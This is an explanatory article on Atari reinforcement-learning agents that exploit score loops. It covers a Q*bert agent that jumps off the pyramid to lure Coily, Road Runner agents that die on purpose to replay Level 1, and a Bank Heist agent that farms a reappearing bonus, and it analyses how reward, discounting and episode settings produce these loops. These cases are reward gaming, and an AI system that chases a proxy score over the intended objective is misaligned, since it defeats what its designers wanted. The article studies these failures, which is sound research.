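# Atari agents that sacrifice lives or repeat parts of a game to collect points

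## How do score, lives and episodes work for an agent playing Atari?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tested these agents on Atari 2600 console games, using the game's score as the reward. A higher score usually means better play, but in several games agents have settled into a score loop, a repeatable stretch of play that adds points without advancing the game.

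In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that jumps off the pyramid so that the enemy chasing it jumps too and dies, then does the same with its next life. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents in Road Runner, a chase along a desert road, die at a precise moment in the first level because the restart sends them back over ground where they can earn points again. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes an agent in Bank Heist that kept collecting the same reappearing bonus until time ran out. This loop doesn't require losing a life.

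Sacrificing lives or repeating parts of a game for points seems much less perverse when you consider what the agent does and doesn't receive from the game, even though it looks perverse to people who have played Atari games themselves.

### What reaches the agent

This work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). ALE is built on an emulator that runs the original cartridges' code on a modern computer. Games run at 60 frames per second at normal speed. For each frame, ALE supplies an image of 160 by 210 pixels and accepts one of 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the button). It also reads the score, and for most games it defines the reward as the change in score from one frame to the next, so if the score goes from 1,250 to 1,275, the reward is 25.

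Researchers usually simplify the picture further. Chrabaszcz and colleagues shrink it to 84 by 84 grey pixels and give the agent the last four of these pictures together, so it can tell which way things are moving. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between.

In Q\*bert, the player earns 25 points for changing a cube to its destination colour, 500 for luring the enemy Coily off the pyramid and 3,100 for completing a round, according to the scoring table in Parker Brothers' *Q bert 1988 Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1988). The agent never sees that table. It learns what earns points by doing it and registering the change in score, so the bonus for completing a round can't affect its learning until it has completed one. It also gets no explicit indication, in the pictures or the rewards, that recolouring the cubes is the object of the game.

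A reward made only of score changes contains no penalty for dying, though a researcher could add one by subtracting points for each death. Saunders and colleagues remark that people who run Atari agents don't mind if the agents die millions of times on the way to mastering a game. Such a reward can also favor not playing at all. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing scored better than any of their learning agents, because an agent that doesn't play never loses a point.

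Agents are often trained on a reward that differs from the raw score. Scores vary enormously in size from game to game, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that some agents therefore clip each reward to its sign (+1, 0 or −1). In Q\*bert, this makes recolouring a cube, killing Coily and completing a round worth 1 each. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards to their sign, so their Q\*bert agent earned twenty times as much for killing Coily as for recolouring a cube.

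### One life, from death to game over

In *Road Runner*, the player starts with three lives, according to the game's page from the Farama Foundation, the non-profit that now maintains ALE. The player loses a life when, for example, the coyote catches the bird, a truck hits it, or it falls off a cliff. The player scores points by eating seeds and steel shot on the road and by destroying the coyote.

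Suppose the coyote catches the bird while the agent still has all three lives. The score does not change, so the reward is 0, the same as for any uneventful moment. The life count drops to two, and the game continues with the bird back on the road at a restart point. The agent keeps the points it has earned so far. The game's programmers chose the restart point in the 1980s, without learning agents in mind.

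After a lost life, the game usually continues and the agent keeps acting. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists a few games that wait for the player before restarting. Breakout and Tennis stay frozen after a lost life until the agent presses the fire button, and Bank Heist waits for a movement. ALE has kept a separate count of the remaining lives since version 0.5.0, according to the Farama Foundation's *FAQ*, but that count goes to the researcher's program. An agent that works from the picture sees only what the game draws on the screen.

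Many games hand out an extra life when the score passes a threshold. The life count goes up by one, and once more the agent's reward is just the points that carried the score over the line. A spare life is worth nothing in itself; it is worth the points that the agent can go on to earn with it. (Q\*bert is awkward here. The Parker Brothers manual promises bonus lives for rounds, one after the first five and another for every four after that, while Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that their agent gained its extra lives through points. The difference matters for how long such an agent can keep going.)

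The agent can keep earning points after each death until it loses its last life, which ends the game. ALE then signals that the game is over, and the agent gets no more points until the researcher's program resets the game.

So when an agent dies, it loses only the reward that it would otherwise have collected. In an invented game with three lives, an agent averages 400 points per life, and every restart is as good as a fresh start. If it dies after collecting only 350 points on its first life, it can expect to finish with 1,150 points instead of 1,200, a loss of 50. If dying that way also earns it 500 points, it gains 450 overall. The agent can also gain from a death that earns nothing, if it restarts somewhere with more reward available than the place where it died.

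### Policy, return and discounting

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its next action from what it sees. An episode is one stretch of play over which the rewards add up. The return is the sum of rewards that training tries to maximise, and researchers mostly do not use the plain sum. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), once for every step that it lies further in the future:

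$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1} R_{t+i}$$

Here R with a subscript is the reward at that step, G is the return from step t, and γ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a Q\*bert agent recolours a cube, makes a hop that earns nothing, and then lures Coily over the edge. Its three rewards are 25, 0 and 500, which add up to 525. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value that Saunders and colleagues used for their Road Runner agent, the return is 25 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.9801 × 500 = 515.05. With γ = 0.5, it would be 25 + 0 + 0.25 × 500 = 150.

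A discount factor of 0.99 hardly changes the value of a point three steps away, but the discount compounds with each step. A point 100 steps away is worth 0.37 of a point now, and one 500 steps away is worth less than 0.007. An agent that chooses an action every fourth frame takes 500 steps in about 33 seconds, so with this setting it gives almost no weight to points more than half a minute away.

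Researchers train agents on the discounted sum of rewards but report the plain score at the end of the game. Machado and colleagues defend this mismatch on empirical grounds, arguing that agents generally score better when they train on the discounted sum, which discourages them from putting off scoring.

Discounting also makes losing a life matter less to the agent. In the invented game above, an early death barely interrupts the flow of points, because the next life starts earning straight away. The death does bring game over nearer, but with two lives in reserve, the points lost to an earlier ending are hundreds or thousands of steps away, and discounting shrinks their value to almost nothing. This is probably partly why, as Machado and colleagues observe, agents whose episodes run to game over often have trouble learning the significance of losing a life.

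Training methods differ in how they use these numbers. A value-based method such as the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind researchers published in 2015, trains a network to estimate the discounted return from each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient method such as A3C, which Saunders and colleagues used to train their Road Runner agents, adjusts the policy network directly to make actions that led to more reward more probable.

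An evolution strategy evaluates whole episodes rather than single actions. It makes many copies of the policy network with small random changes, plays an episode with each copy and moves the network towards the copies with the highest total scores. Chrabaszcz and colleagues made 798 copies per round and built the next network from the best 50. Because only the total score matters, a point earned in the last minute of an episode is worth as much as one earned in the first.

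### Where an episode ends

In the original ALE, an episode begins with the first frame after a reset and ends at game over. Researchers have added two other ways to end an episode, and both change how much a life is worth to the agent.

A time limit can end an episode. Bellemare and colleagues allowed for one because a few games might otherwise never finish, such as Tennis, where an agent could refuse to serve forever. In their own experiments, they stopped play after five minutes. By 2019 most researchers allowed thirty minutes, according to Toromanoff and colleagues, who argued for letting episodes run for up to 100 hours and stopping early only if five minutes passed without any reward. A loop that scores steadily would not trigger that rule. Chrabaszcz and colleagues capped episodes at 25,000 steps, or about 28 minutes if each step covers four frames. Under any such limit, lives left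 when time runs out are worth nothing, so an agent that would have survived to the limit anyway can use up its spare lives without penalty.

The other ending is life-loss termination, a training setting that treats the loss of one life as the end of the episode, though the game goes on. The DQN researchers trained their agents this way and then tested them on complete games. According to the *Atari Wrappers* documentation of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library, the learning algorithm receives a signal that the episode is over whenever the life count falls, but the emulator resets only when the game is over. If lives remain, the next episode starts wherever the game has put the character.

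Life-loss termination greatly changes the return an agent calculates for an action that loses a life. Suppose an agent dies at this step, for a reward of 0, and would earn 100 points at each of the next two steps. If the episode runs to game over, the return for the fatal action, with a discount factor of 0.99, is 0 + 0.99 × 100 + 0.9801 × 100 = 197.01. With life-loss termination it is 0. The agent still earns the 200 points, but they count towards a new episode instead of the action that caused the death. The setting therefore directly affects the return from any loop that includes a death.

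Researchers disagree about whether losing a life should end a training episode. According to Stable-Baselines3, ending it there helps value estimation, which means predicting how much reward will follow. Machado and colleagues recommended that only game over should end an episode. They argued that a general learner should do without game-specific knowledge such as a life counter. Bellemare and colleagues had also found in 2016 that ending episodes at each lost life could hurt performance. Toromanoff and colleagues added that the setting makes comparisons with agents trained without it unfair, because it can help an agent learn to avoid death.

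The Farama Foundation, which maintains ALE, agrees with the critics. It strongly encourages researchers not to end episodes when a life is lost, and asks those who do to report it clearly. Its standard preprocessing code, *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, still includes the option but leaves it off by default. When a researcher turns it on, the code compares the life count before and after each frame and ends the episode if the count has fallen.

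### Three kinds of loop

Machado and colleagues warned in 2017 that in some games an agent can maximise its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal. What the agent loses by doing this varies from loop to loop.

In a sacrifice loop, the agent gives up a life to earn points. The standard example is the Q\*bert agent's jump, in which the agent's fall causes an enemy to fall too, and the enemy's fall earns points. Each time, the agent loses whatever else it would have earned with that life. It can repeat the loop only while it has lives left, so the loop can outlast the starting lives only if the game awards new ones along the way.

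In a replay loop, the agent also loses a life, but the death itself earns no points. The agent dies because the restart puts it back where it can earn points again, as in Road Runner. It then earns them through ordinary play over a stretch it has already been through.

The third kind doesn't require the agent to lose a life. The Bank Heist agent discovered that bonuses reappear when the level changes and kept collecting the same one. Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The agent uses up only time, so it can repeat the loop until it reaches a time limit or makes a mistake. The real loss is the points it could have earned in that time by moving on. An agent that has rarely or never reached the later levels has little experience for estimating how many points that would be.

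## Why did the Q*bert agent jump to its death again and again?

Each jump destroys an enemy worth 500 points, and because of a bug in the 1983 cartridge, the agent almost certainly doesn't lose a life. The researchers who trained the agent first wrote that the kill earned enough points to replace the life lost in the jump. Some retellings still include this explanation, but it doesn't fit the game's rules, and the researchers dropped it within months.

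### Coily and the edge of the pyramid

Q\*bert hops diagonally from cube to cube. On the first level, one hop turns a cube to its destination colour, and the cube stays that way. On later levels, a cube may need two hops, or may lose its destination colour when Q\*bert lands on it again. A round ends when the whole pyramid has changed colour. The game has five levels of four rounds each and then repeats the fifth level. The player starts with four Q\*berts, one on the top cube and three in reserve, which are shown at the top of the screen.

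Red and purple balls roll down the pyramid and squash Q\*bert if they hit him. When a purple ball reaches the bottom, it hatches into Coily, a snake that chases Q\*bert from cube to cube. According to the Parker Brothers manual, the only way to get rid of Coily is to use a flying disc, a small platform that floats beside the pyramid. The player waits on the cube next to the disc until Coily comes close and then hops aboard. The disc carries Q\*bert back to the top, Coily leaps after him into empty space, and the player gets 500 points.

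The player normally loses a life when Q\*bert hops off the pyramid where there is no disc. According to Atari's *Q\*bert*, a 1987 manual for the same game, the next Q\*bert starts where the last one was if a ball or Coily squashed him, but on the top cube if he fell off the pyramid.

### How the researchers trained the agent

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI showed that a fairly elaborate evolution strategy could learn to play Atari games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg wanted to know whether a much simpler one from the 1970s would do as well. They tested it on eight games, from easy ones such as Pong to harder ones such as Alien and Q\*bert.

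Their policy is a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, which the formula below calls θ. Each round of training ranks the 798 randomly altered copies by score and moves θ towards the best 50:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\varepsilon_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\log 50.5-\log j}{\sum_{k=1}^{50}\left(\log 50.5-\log k\right)}$$

Here ε with the subscript j is the noise that produced the copy in jth place, σ sets the size of the noise, and w is the weight that each copy gets. The weights fall steeply, from about 8% of the total for the winner to about 0.02% for the copy in fiftieth place. So if one of the 798 copies happens to jump when Coily follows it, and that puts it at the top of the ranking, its noise counts for more in the next network than any other copy's, regardless of why the jump raised its score.

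The team ran training three times for each game, for ten hours on 400 processors each time. They label these runs "5 hours" because 800 processors would have needed about half the time. They then tested each trained network on 30 episodes, each starting with a random wait of up to 30 steps so that the games would not all begin identically.

They deliberately let an episode continue after a death, to allow "the learning of strategies that span across multiple lives". A copy's rank therefore depended on its total score across all its lives, which favoured a loop in Q\*bert that involved repeated deaths.

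The second setting is the unclipped reward. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think it led their agents to pursue whatever gave the most points, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. Their best Space Invaders agent never missed the mother ship that occasionally crosses the top of the screen, and their Alien agent went to the spot where new enemies appear and killed them there.

### One turn of the loop

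The Q\*bert agent begins by playing more or less normally and picking up some points on the first pyramid. Then it stops trying to finish the pyramid and repeats the following:

1. It stays near the edge until Coily is right next to it. Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a catalogue of bugs and tricks in the game, places the agent's jumping-off point on the left-hand cube just below the top.
2. It hops off the side of the pyramid, where there is no disc.
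3. Coily follows, as he would if there were a disc, and both of them fall.
4. The score goes up for the kill.
5. Q\*bert reappears. If the manuals' rule for falls applies here too, he is back on the top cube, one hop from the place where he jumped.
6. Another Coily comes after him, and the agent does it again.

Coily follows the agent off the pyramid only if he is close when it jumps, so an agent that jumps too early falls and earns no points.

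The restart rule also makes this behavior easier to learn. After a fall, Q\*bert returns to almost the right place to jump again, so the network needs to learn only a short stretch of play, which it can then use many times. If the game put him at the bottom of the pyramid instead, the agent would have to climb back past the balls before each jump.

### Does the kill pay for the life?

In the first version of their paper, which reached the news in February 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent loses a life when it jumps but earns enough points from the kill to gain another. That would make the behavior a self-funding loop, a sacrifice loop whose points earn at least as many extra lives as the agent loses.

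It is easy to work out what this would require. Say the agent starts with n lives, earns p points per jump, and gets an extra life every L points. After D deaths it has earned pD points, and those have brought it pD/L extra lives. The game ends when the deaths have used up the starting lives and the extra ones:

$$D = n + \frac{pD}{L} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \frac{n}{1 - p/L}$$

If an agent starts with n lives, earns p points per fatal jump and gains an extra life every L points, it runs out of lives after roughly n/(1 − p/L) deaths when p is less than L. For example, with four lives, 500 points per jump and a hypothetical extra life every 1,000 points, each jump earns half a life, and the formula gives eight deaths instead of four. The actual number would be seven, because the game awards only whole lives and the agent would finish half a life short of another. If the threshold were 500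 points, each jump would earn back the full life it used, and the loop could go on forever, as it could whenever p is at least L.

For Q\*bert on the Atari 2600, p is 500. The researchers' explanation therefore holds only if the game awards an extra life at least every 500 points. That is one life for every twenty cubes recoloured, which would make the game very hard to lose.

The cartridge doesn't seem to give extra lives for points. According to the Parker Brothers manual, players earn bonus Q\*berts by completing rounds, and Atari's manual, printed four years later, has the same rule and point values. An agent that stays on the first pyramid never completes a round, so it never earns an extra life, however many Coilys it kills.

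If the game gave no extra lives for points, p/L would be zero and D would equal n. The agent would jump to its death four times and collect at most 2,000 points before the game ended. It would score more by finishing the first pyramid, which brings a bonus of 3,100 points.

The idea may have come from other versions of Q\*bert, which do award lives for points. In a different home version, according to its Parker Brothers manual, players get a bonus Q\*bert at 6,000 points and another every 12,000 after that. The explanation would fail even under those rules. With four lives and an extra one every 6,000 points, the formula gives 4.4 deaths, so in practice the loop would still end at the fourth.

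The manual could describe the code incorrectly, but the error would have to be very large for 500 points to earn an extra life. There is a simpler explanation of how the agent kept playing.

### A fall that costs no life

The researchers changed their explanation when they published the paper in the IJCAI conference proceedings later in 2018. They removed the passage about earning an extra life and wrote instead that the loop "turned out to be a known bug". For a reason they couldn't identify, the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life, so the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

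Players had found a similar trick. Atari Compendium credits the player Tom E. Swingle with discovering that Q\*bert can jump off the top of the pyramid to the right without losing a life when Coily is close behind. According to the site, a player can use this to score past 100,000, where the counter rolls over, without leaving the first pyramid. The site lists the Freiburg agent's jump separately, as a similar glitch on the left side.

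mckafka99 (2018), in *qbert infinite points*, started a discussion of the agent on AtariAge, a forum for people who still play these consoles. A member called FujiSkunk replied there with a description of the same trick at the top cube. Q\*bert appears to die, Coily jumps after him, and the death "won't count against you". He said that it works every time.

The bug changes the ledger. Let c be the number of lives that each jump costs, so that the formula becomes

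$$D = \frac{n}{c - p/L}$$

An ordinary fall uses up one life (c = 1), so if the game awards no extra lives for points, the loop lasts n jumps. If a jump uses up no lives (c = 0), the agent can repeat it until it mistimes a jump, something else kills it, or the episode reaches its time limit.

The Q\*bert agent is the best-known example of a sacrifice loop, but an odd one, because it doesn't really sacrifice anything. Each jump off the pyramid gains 500 points and loses nothing overall. The researchers called the repeated jumps suicide, as a person watching naturally would.

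The mistake may have come from watching the video, though this is a guess. Q\*bert dies and then has as many lives as before. A viewer who doesn't know about the bug could reasonably conclude that the points earned him an extra life, since many games of the period award lives that way.

A log of lives and score would settle the matter, but neither version of the paper contains one. It wouldn't be hard to make one by using the lives() function, which the Farama Foundation documents, to record the life count next to the score on every frame while the agent jumps.

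If the first explanation were right, the logged life count would drop by one at each fall and rise by one after the score increased. If the published explanation is right, the score rises by 500 and the life count doesn't change. If the fall were an ordinary death under the manual's rules, the count would drop with each jump until the fourth ended the game. Logging every frame would be better than logging every fourth, since the game might take a life away and restore it almost at once.

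The same log would help anyone trying to stop the loop with life-loss termination. That setting ends an episode when the life count falls, so it has no effect on this jump if the count doesn't fall.

### The blinking pyramid

The same study found another way to collect points in Q\*bert, and people often confuse the two. In this one the agent finishes the first pyramid, which it never does in the bait loop. The game should then move on to the next round, but instead the cubes start to blink. The agent hops between them, seemingly at random, and the score quickly rises to nearly a million before the episode runs out of time.

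CinemaBlend's *An AI Has Discovered A Never Before Found Q-Bert Glitch* shows how the two tricks get confused. It describes the agent luring enemies off the edge to earn an extra life, then discovering the blinking cubes while hopping around after a kill, as if the first trick led to the second, but the paper treats them as separate solutions.

The video of the blinking pyramid also shows deaths, so it doesn't help. In another AtariAge thread about the agent, *ai beats qbert in all new way* (LS650, 2018), a sceptical member complained that the agent wasted three lives by jumping off the bottom row before it finished the pyramid with its last one. He suspected a faulty emulator.

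The glitch doesn't seem to come from the emulator. In the thread mckafka99 started, a player called gsampson35 reported that he had reproduced it on his own console. He followed the agent's pattern of moves, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved. Atari Compendium confirms that without the pause, a red Coily appears and the game goes on to the next round as usual.

FujiSkunk wrote that he had run into this bug as a player, often enough to recognise it as a bug in the game, but he could never trigger it reliably and always died before he could use it. The published paper therefore slightly overstates the discovery when it calls the bug previously unknown. The training added a sequence of moves that someone else could copy.

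Nobody has shown what goes wrong inside the cartridge. In 2020 a member, ChildOfCv, offered a theory in the thread begun by LS650. When a round ends, the game counts down a bonus, and it stores the countdown in memory directly after a list of the horizontal positions of the objects falling down the pyramid. If a known fault in Coily's movement carried him down two rows instead of one, he would land in a seventh row that doesn't exist, and the game would keep writing his position over the countdown. The countdown would never reach zero, so the round would never end. ChildOfCv said he hadn't tested this.

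The two tricks lead to very different scores. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report the following average scores for Q\*bert, with 30 test episodes per run. They also trained their own version of OpenAI's evolution strategy for comparison.

| Method | Training | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple evolution strategy | "1 hour" | 8,000 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 |
| Simple evolution strategy | "5 hours" | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |
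| OpenAI's strategy | "1 hour" | 8,275 ± 0 | 1,400 ± 0 | 1,250 ± 0 |
| OpenAI's strategy | "5 hours" | 12,775 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

Most of these networks got exactly the same score in all 30 episodes, but the scores of the one that averaged 263,242 varied widely, with a spread larger than their average.

In the first version of the paper, Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the network that found the blinking pyramid failed to trigger it in 22 of its 30 test episodes and scored low in those. In the other eight, it scored close to a million points each. Eight million points over 30 episodes is about 267,000 per episode, very near the average in the table.

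The spread of the scores also fits this explanation. If the eight good episodes all had one score, the 22 bad ones all had another, and the figure after the ± is a standard deviation, then only scores of about 981,000 and 2,100 give both the average and the spread. The average of 263,242 therefore comes from an agent that usually did badly and sometimes scored very high, and hardly any of it can have come from luring Coily off the pyramid.

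Killing Coily couldn't have produced a score of 981,000 points. At 500 points each, that would take 1,962 kills, or one every 0.85 seconds of a 28-minute episode. Each Coily also has to roll down the pyramid as a ball and hatch before the agent can kill it.

The paper doesn't specify which run produced the bait loop, so it's unclear how much the loop itself earned. The run that averaged 16,673 points may be the one, but that score amounts to at most 33 kills, or one every 50 seconds if the loop lasted the whole episode. That seems slow for a trick that players have used to pass 100,000 points.

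The run that produced the bait loop may not be in the table, which covers only the three runs that built the next network from the best 50 copies. The researchers also did three runs each with the best 10, 20, 100, 200 and 400 copies, and the loop could have come from any of the 18 runs.

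## Why would an agent die in order to be sent back?

In most Atari games, losing a life also moves the character to a restart location, so dying can be a quick way to get there. In Road Runner, agents die to get back to where points are easy to collect. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of underground rooms full of traps, an agent gave up lives to get past dangers and to avoid walking.

### What Road Runner pays for

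Atari released Road Runner, a port of an arcade game, for the 2600 in 1989. The bird runs left along a desert road with Wile E. Coyote behind it. In *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021) report that the player scores 100 points for picking up bird seed and 1,000 for getting a vehicle to run over the Coyote. According to Atari's manual, the value of seed rises during play, so 100 is probably only the starting value.

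TASVideos, a site where players build near-perfect runs of old games frame by frame, has a detailed account of the game by a player called Lobsterzelda. Seed, trucks and landmines appear at random, and the Coyote comes back a few seconds after something kills him. So if the Road Runner has to cover the same stretch of road twice, it should find new seed the second time and get another chance at the Coyote.

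Level 1 is also the safest level for collecting points. Lobsterzelda calls it a tutorial, since the Coyote never catches a Road Runner that keeps running left. That is still true on Level 2, but the player has to jump over mines and pits. From Level 3, the Coyote puts on roller skates when he falls too far behind, and Level 4 adds guns and a rocket on a narrow road.

The game repeats after eight levels, but a copy of Level 5 replaces Level 1 in every later round. An agent that finishes Level 1, the easiest part of the game, can therefore return to it only by starting a new game. It can't stay on Level 1 indefinitely either, because it has to keep running left to stay safe, and running left eventually ends the level.

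Saunders and colleagues don't say exactly where the bird restarts after a death, but their description fits restart points spaced along the road better than the alternatives. They write that the agent has to die at a precise time and that it then repeats part of Level 1. With spaced restart points, an agent that dies just before reaching the next one goes back to the last one and covers the ground in between again. If the bird restarted where it died, nothing would repeat. If it always went back to the beginning of the level, the agent would repeat everything it had covered, and it would do best to die as late as possible.

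This is only an inference. Anyone with the game could check it by dying at ten places along Level 1 and noting where the bird reappears.

### How the death pays

According to Saunders and colleagues, the agent loops because it earns more points by repeating part of Level 1 than it would on Level 2. Level 2 would earn it less because that level takes a long time to master.

In an invented example, an agent earns 1,500 points in a stretch of Level 1 by collecting five seeds and flattening the Coyote once. It is new to Level 2, where it collects three seeds for 300 points before a mine kills it. It has three lives and gets no extra ones.

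If the agent goes on to Level 2 at the first opportunity, it earns 1,500 points on Level 1 and then 300 with each of its three lives, or 2,400 in total. If it dies at the right moment on its first two lives, it collects the 1,500 points on Level 1 three times, goes on to Level 2 with its last life and finishes with 4,800. A third death on Level 1 would gain it nothing, because the game would end instead of sending the bird back.

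The agent doesn't do this sum, of course. A3C, the training method that Saunders and colleagues used, gets to the same result through its estimates of how much reward will follow from each situation. In their set-up it updates the network every 20 steps. For the first action in such a stretch, it compares what the agent got with what it expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=1}^{20} \gamma^{\,i-1} R_{t+i} + \gamma^{20}\, V(S_{t+20}) - V(S_t)$$

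R is the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor, and V is the network's estimate of the discounted future reward from a given situation. Training makes the action more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

Suppose the agent is near the end of Level 1 and will earn nothing in the next 20 steps whatever it does. If it keeps running, it will be at the start of Level 2, where it has mostly died quickly, so V is low, say 2. If the Coyote catches it, it will be back on a familiar stretch of Level 1, where V is 12. With γ at 0.99, the first two terms of the formula come to about 1.6 for running and 9.8 for getting caught. V for the current situation is the same in both cases, so training favours getting caught.

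An agent early in training dies constantly, and it needs to die this way by accident only a few times for training to begin reinforcing it. The loop also depends on the episode continuing after the death. If losing a life ended the episode, getting caught would be worth 0 because no more points could follow. Saunders and colleagues ended training episodes at each lost life for their deep Q-network agent in Space Invaders, but they list no such rule for Road Runner.

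Timing the death probably requires some sense of where the bird is on the road. The agent saw a cropped grey picture of 42 by 42 pixels, but its network carried information from one step to the next, so it didn't have to judge from a single picture.

These deaths are hard to explain as clumsiness. When Saunders and colleagues later tried to block deaths on Level 1, one agent began running along the very top of the screen to the top right corner, where it waited for the Coyote to kill it.

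### Does it die "to avoid losing in level 2"?

Saunders and colleagues say that the agent dies because it gets more points that way. They don't mention any attempt to avoid losing. Their explanation therefore differs from a one-line summary, common in collections of misbehaving AI systems, in which the agent kills itself "to avoid losing in level 2".

Dying carries no direct penalty on either level, and an agent trying to avoid losing lives would be unlikely to start by sacrificing one on the easiest level of the game. The summary still has some basis. The agent scores few points on Level 2 at first largely because it soon dies there, so those deaths are part of the reason it scores more on Level 1.

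The two explanations also predict different behavior. If someone altered Level 2 so that nothing on it could kill the bird but almost all the seed was gone, an agent that died to avoid losing would no longer have a reason to stay on Level 1, while an agent that died for points would have a stronger one. If Level 2 instead killed the bird every ten seconds but gave 5,000 points each time, an agent that died for points should try to get there quickly. Saunders and colleagues did not run a test like this, but everything known about the agent's reward supports the explanation based on points.

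The behaviour depends on how well the agent plays Level 2, which is the most useful part of their account and is also missing from the summary. They call the loop a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score even though a very different policy might do better. In a footnote, they add that Road Runner does give agents an incentive to avoid these deaths, but that their agents do not become good enough to learn it.

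### How well documented is the loop?

Researchers knew that agents could exploit the score in Road Runner before Saunders and colleagues described it. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) sorted Atari games by how hard it is for an agent to discover how to play them well. They called a game easy if an agent could score highly by mostly repeating what had worked and occasionally trying a random action. They then split the easy games by whether such an agent finds a score exploit, which they defined as a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. Road Runner is one of the eight games they listed as having such an exploit.

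They call their classification rough, and they don't describe what the agents did in Road Runner or how many points it earned them. Still, the classification fits the replay loop well, because an agent will run into the Coyote often enough by chance to find the loop without any clever exploration.

In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues write that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner with a score exploit that differs greatly from human play, but they don't describe the exploit. Saunders and colleagues write that agents are known to discover it, citing Bellemare and colleagues, whose paper only lists the game's name in a column. All three papers, from 2016 and 2017, agree that there is an exploit, but only Saunders and colleagues describe an agent dying to repeat Level 1, in a short passage and the accompanying videos. The other two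 papers may well refer to the same behaviour, though neither confirms it.

The three groups also gave their agents different rewards. Saunders and colleagues divided the Road Runner score by 100, so running over the Coyote was still worth ten times as much as a seed. Bellemare and colleagues limited each reward to between −1 and 1 when they trained with A3C, so the Coyote and a seed were worth the same. Hester and colleagues used the logarithm of the score change, which makes the Coyote worth about one and a half seeds. If all three groups were referring to the same loop, it probably doesn't depend on the large bonus for the Coyote, and a stretch of road with plenty of seed would be enough to produce it.

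### What human demonstrations changed

Hester and colleagues tested whether recordings of a person playing could save an agent from the long period of terrible play at the start of training. These recordings gave the agent examples of Road Runner played in the ordinary way.

A person played each of 42 games between three and twelve times. The agent first trained on these recordings alone, for 750,000 updates, before it played at all. Part of this training pushed it to prefer the person's action to every other action:

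$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return from action a in situation s, and a_E is the person's action. The margin l is 0 for the person's action and 0.8 for any other. If the agent values the person's action at 5.0 and the best alternative at 4.5, the formula gives 4.5 + 0.8 − 5.0 = 0.3. Training reduces this toward zero, which requires the agent to value the person's action at least 0.8 above any other.

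After this first phase, the agent played for itself and learned from the score as well. It kept the recordings in its memory permanently and continued to train on them. This training pushed it towards the person's choices only in the recorded situations, not in situations it got into by itself, such as a risky wait for the Coyote at a point where the person had kept running.

The agent had little to imitate in Road Runner, where the set of recordings was the smallest for any game, at 5,574 steps, and the person's best score was 20,200. For the first 36 million steps, the agent trained on these recordings scored higher than the same kind of agent trained without demonstrations. After that, the two scored about the same, and both ended up above the person's best score.

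The demonstrations therefore gave the agent a better start but no lasting advantage in score. The agent may have stopped playing like the human demonstrator once it found the exploit, as Hester and colleagues say agents in this game typically do. The matching scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit both agents having learned to play the later levels well, and the paper doesn't describe what this agent was doing by the end.

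An agent can beat the human scores for Road Runner, and so be called "superhuman", without playing better than someone who knows the game well. If each recorded step of the person's play covers four frames, as it does for the agent, 5,574 steps are only about six minutes of play. That was spread over at least three games, so the average was two minutes a game or less. Lobsterzelda's run takes 13 minutes and 31 seconds for 16 levels, or about 51 seconds a level, so the person probably didn't get past the first few. The human baseline that Bai and colleagues use is lower still, at 7,845.

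### What a high score can't show

Later papers often report Road Runner scores without saying how the agent earned them. The scores in these papers show why it is unsafe to assume that a high score comes from the loop.

| Player | Road Runner score | How it played |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions, from Bai and colleagues | 12 | At random |
| Human baseline, from Bai and colleagues | 7,845 | A person playing |
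| Best human demonstration, from Hester and colleagues | 20,200 | A person playing |
| Agent trained by Bai and colleagues | 21,831 | Lured the Coyote under trucks and reached a new round |
| A3C with a novelty bonus, listed as trained without life-loss termination, from Bellemare and colleagues | 49,030 | Not described |
| The same method, trained with life-loss termination | 50,646 | Not described |

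Unusually, Bai and colleagues looked at what their agent did. Their method gives the agent a bonus for situations in which its estimates differ from one another, which suggests that it has little experience of them. They recorded the bonus through one game of 1,152 steps and examined 16 moments when the bonus jumped. At most of these, the agent was dodging a truck or using one to get rid of the Coyote, and at the last two it had reached a new round. This looks like ordinary, fairly skilful play, and it produced a score within 10% of the best human demonstration. But this was only one game, and the moments were chosen because the bonus was high, so the agent could still have repeated parts of the game at other times.

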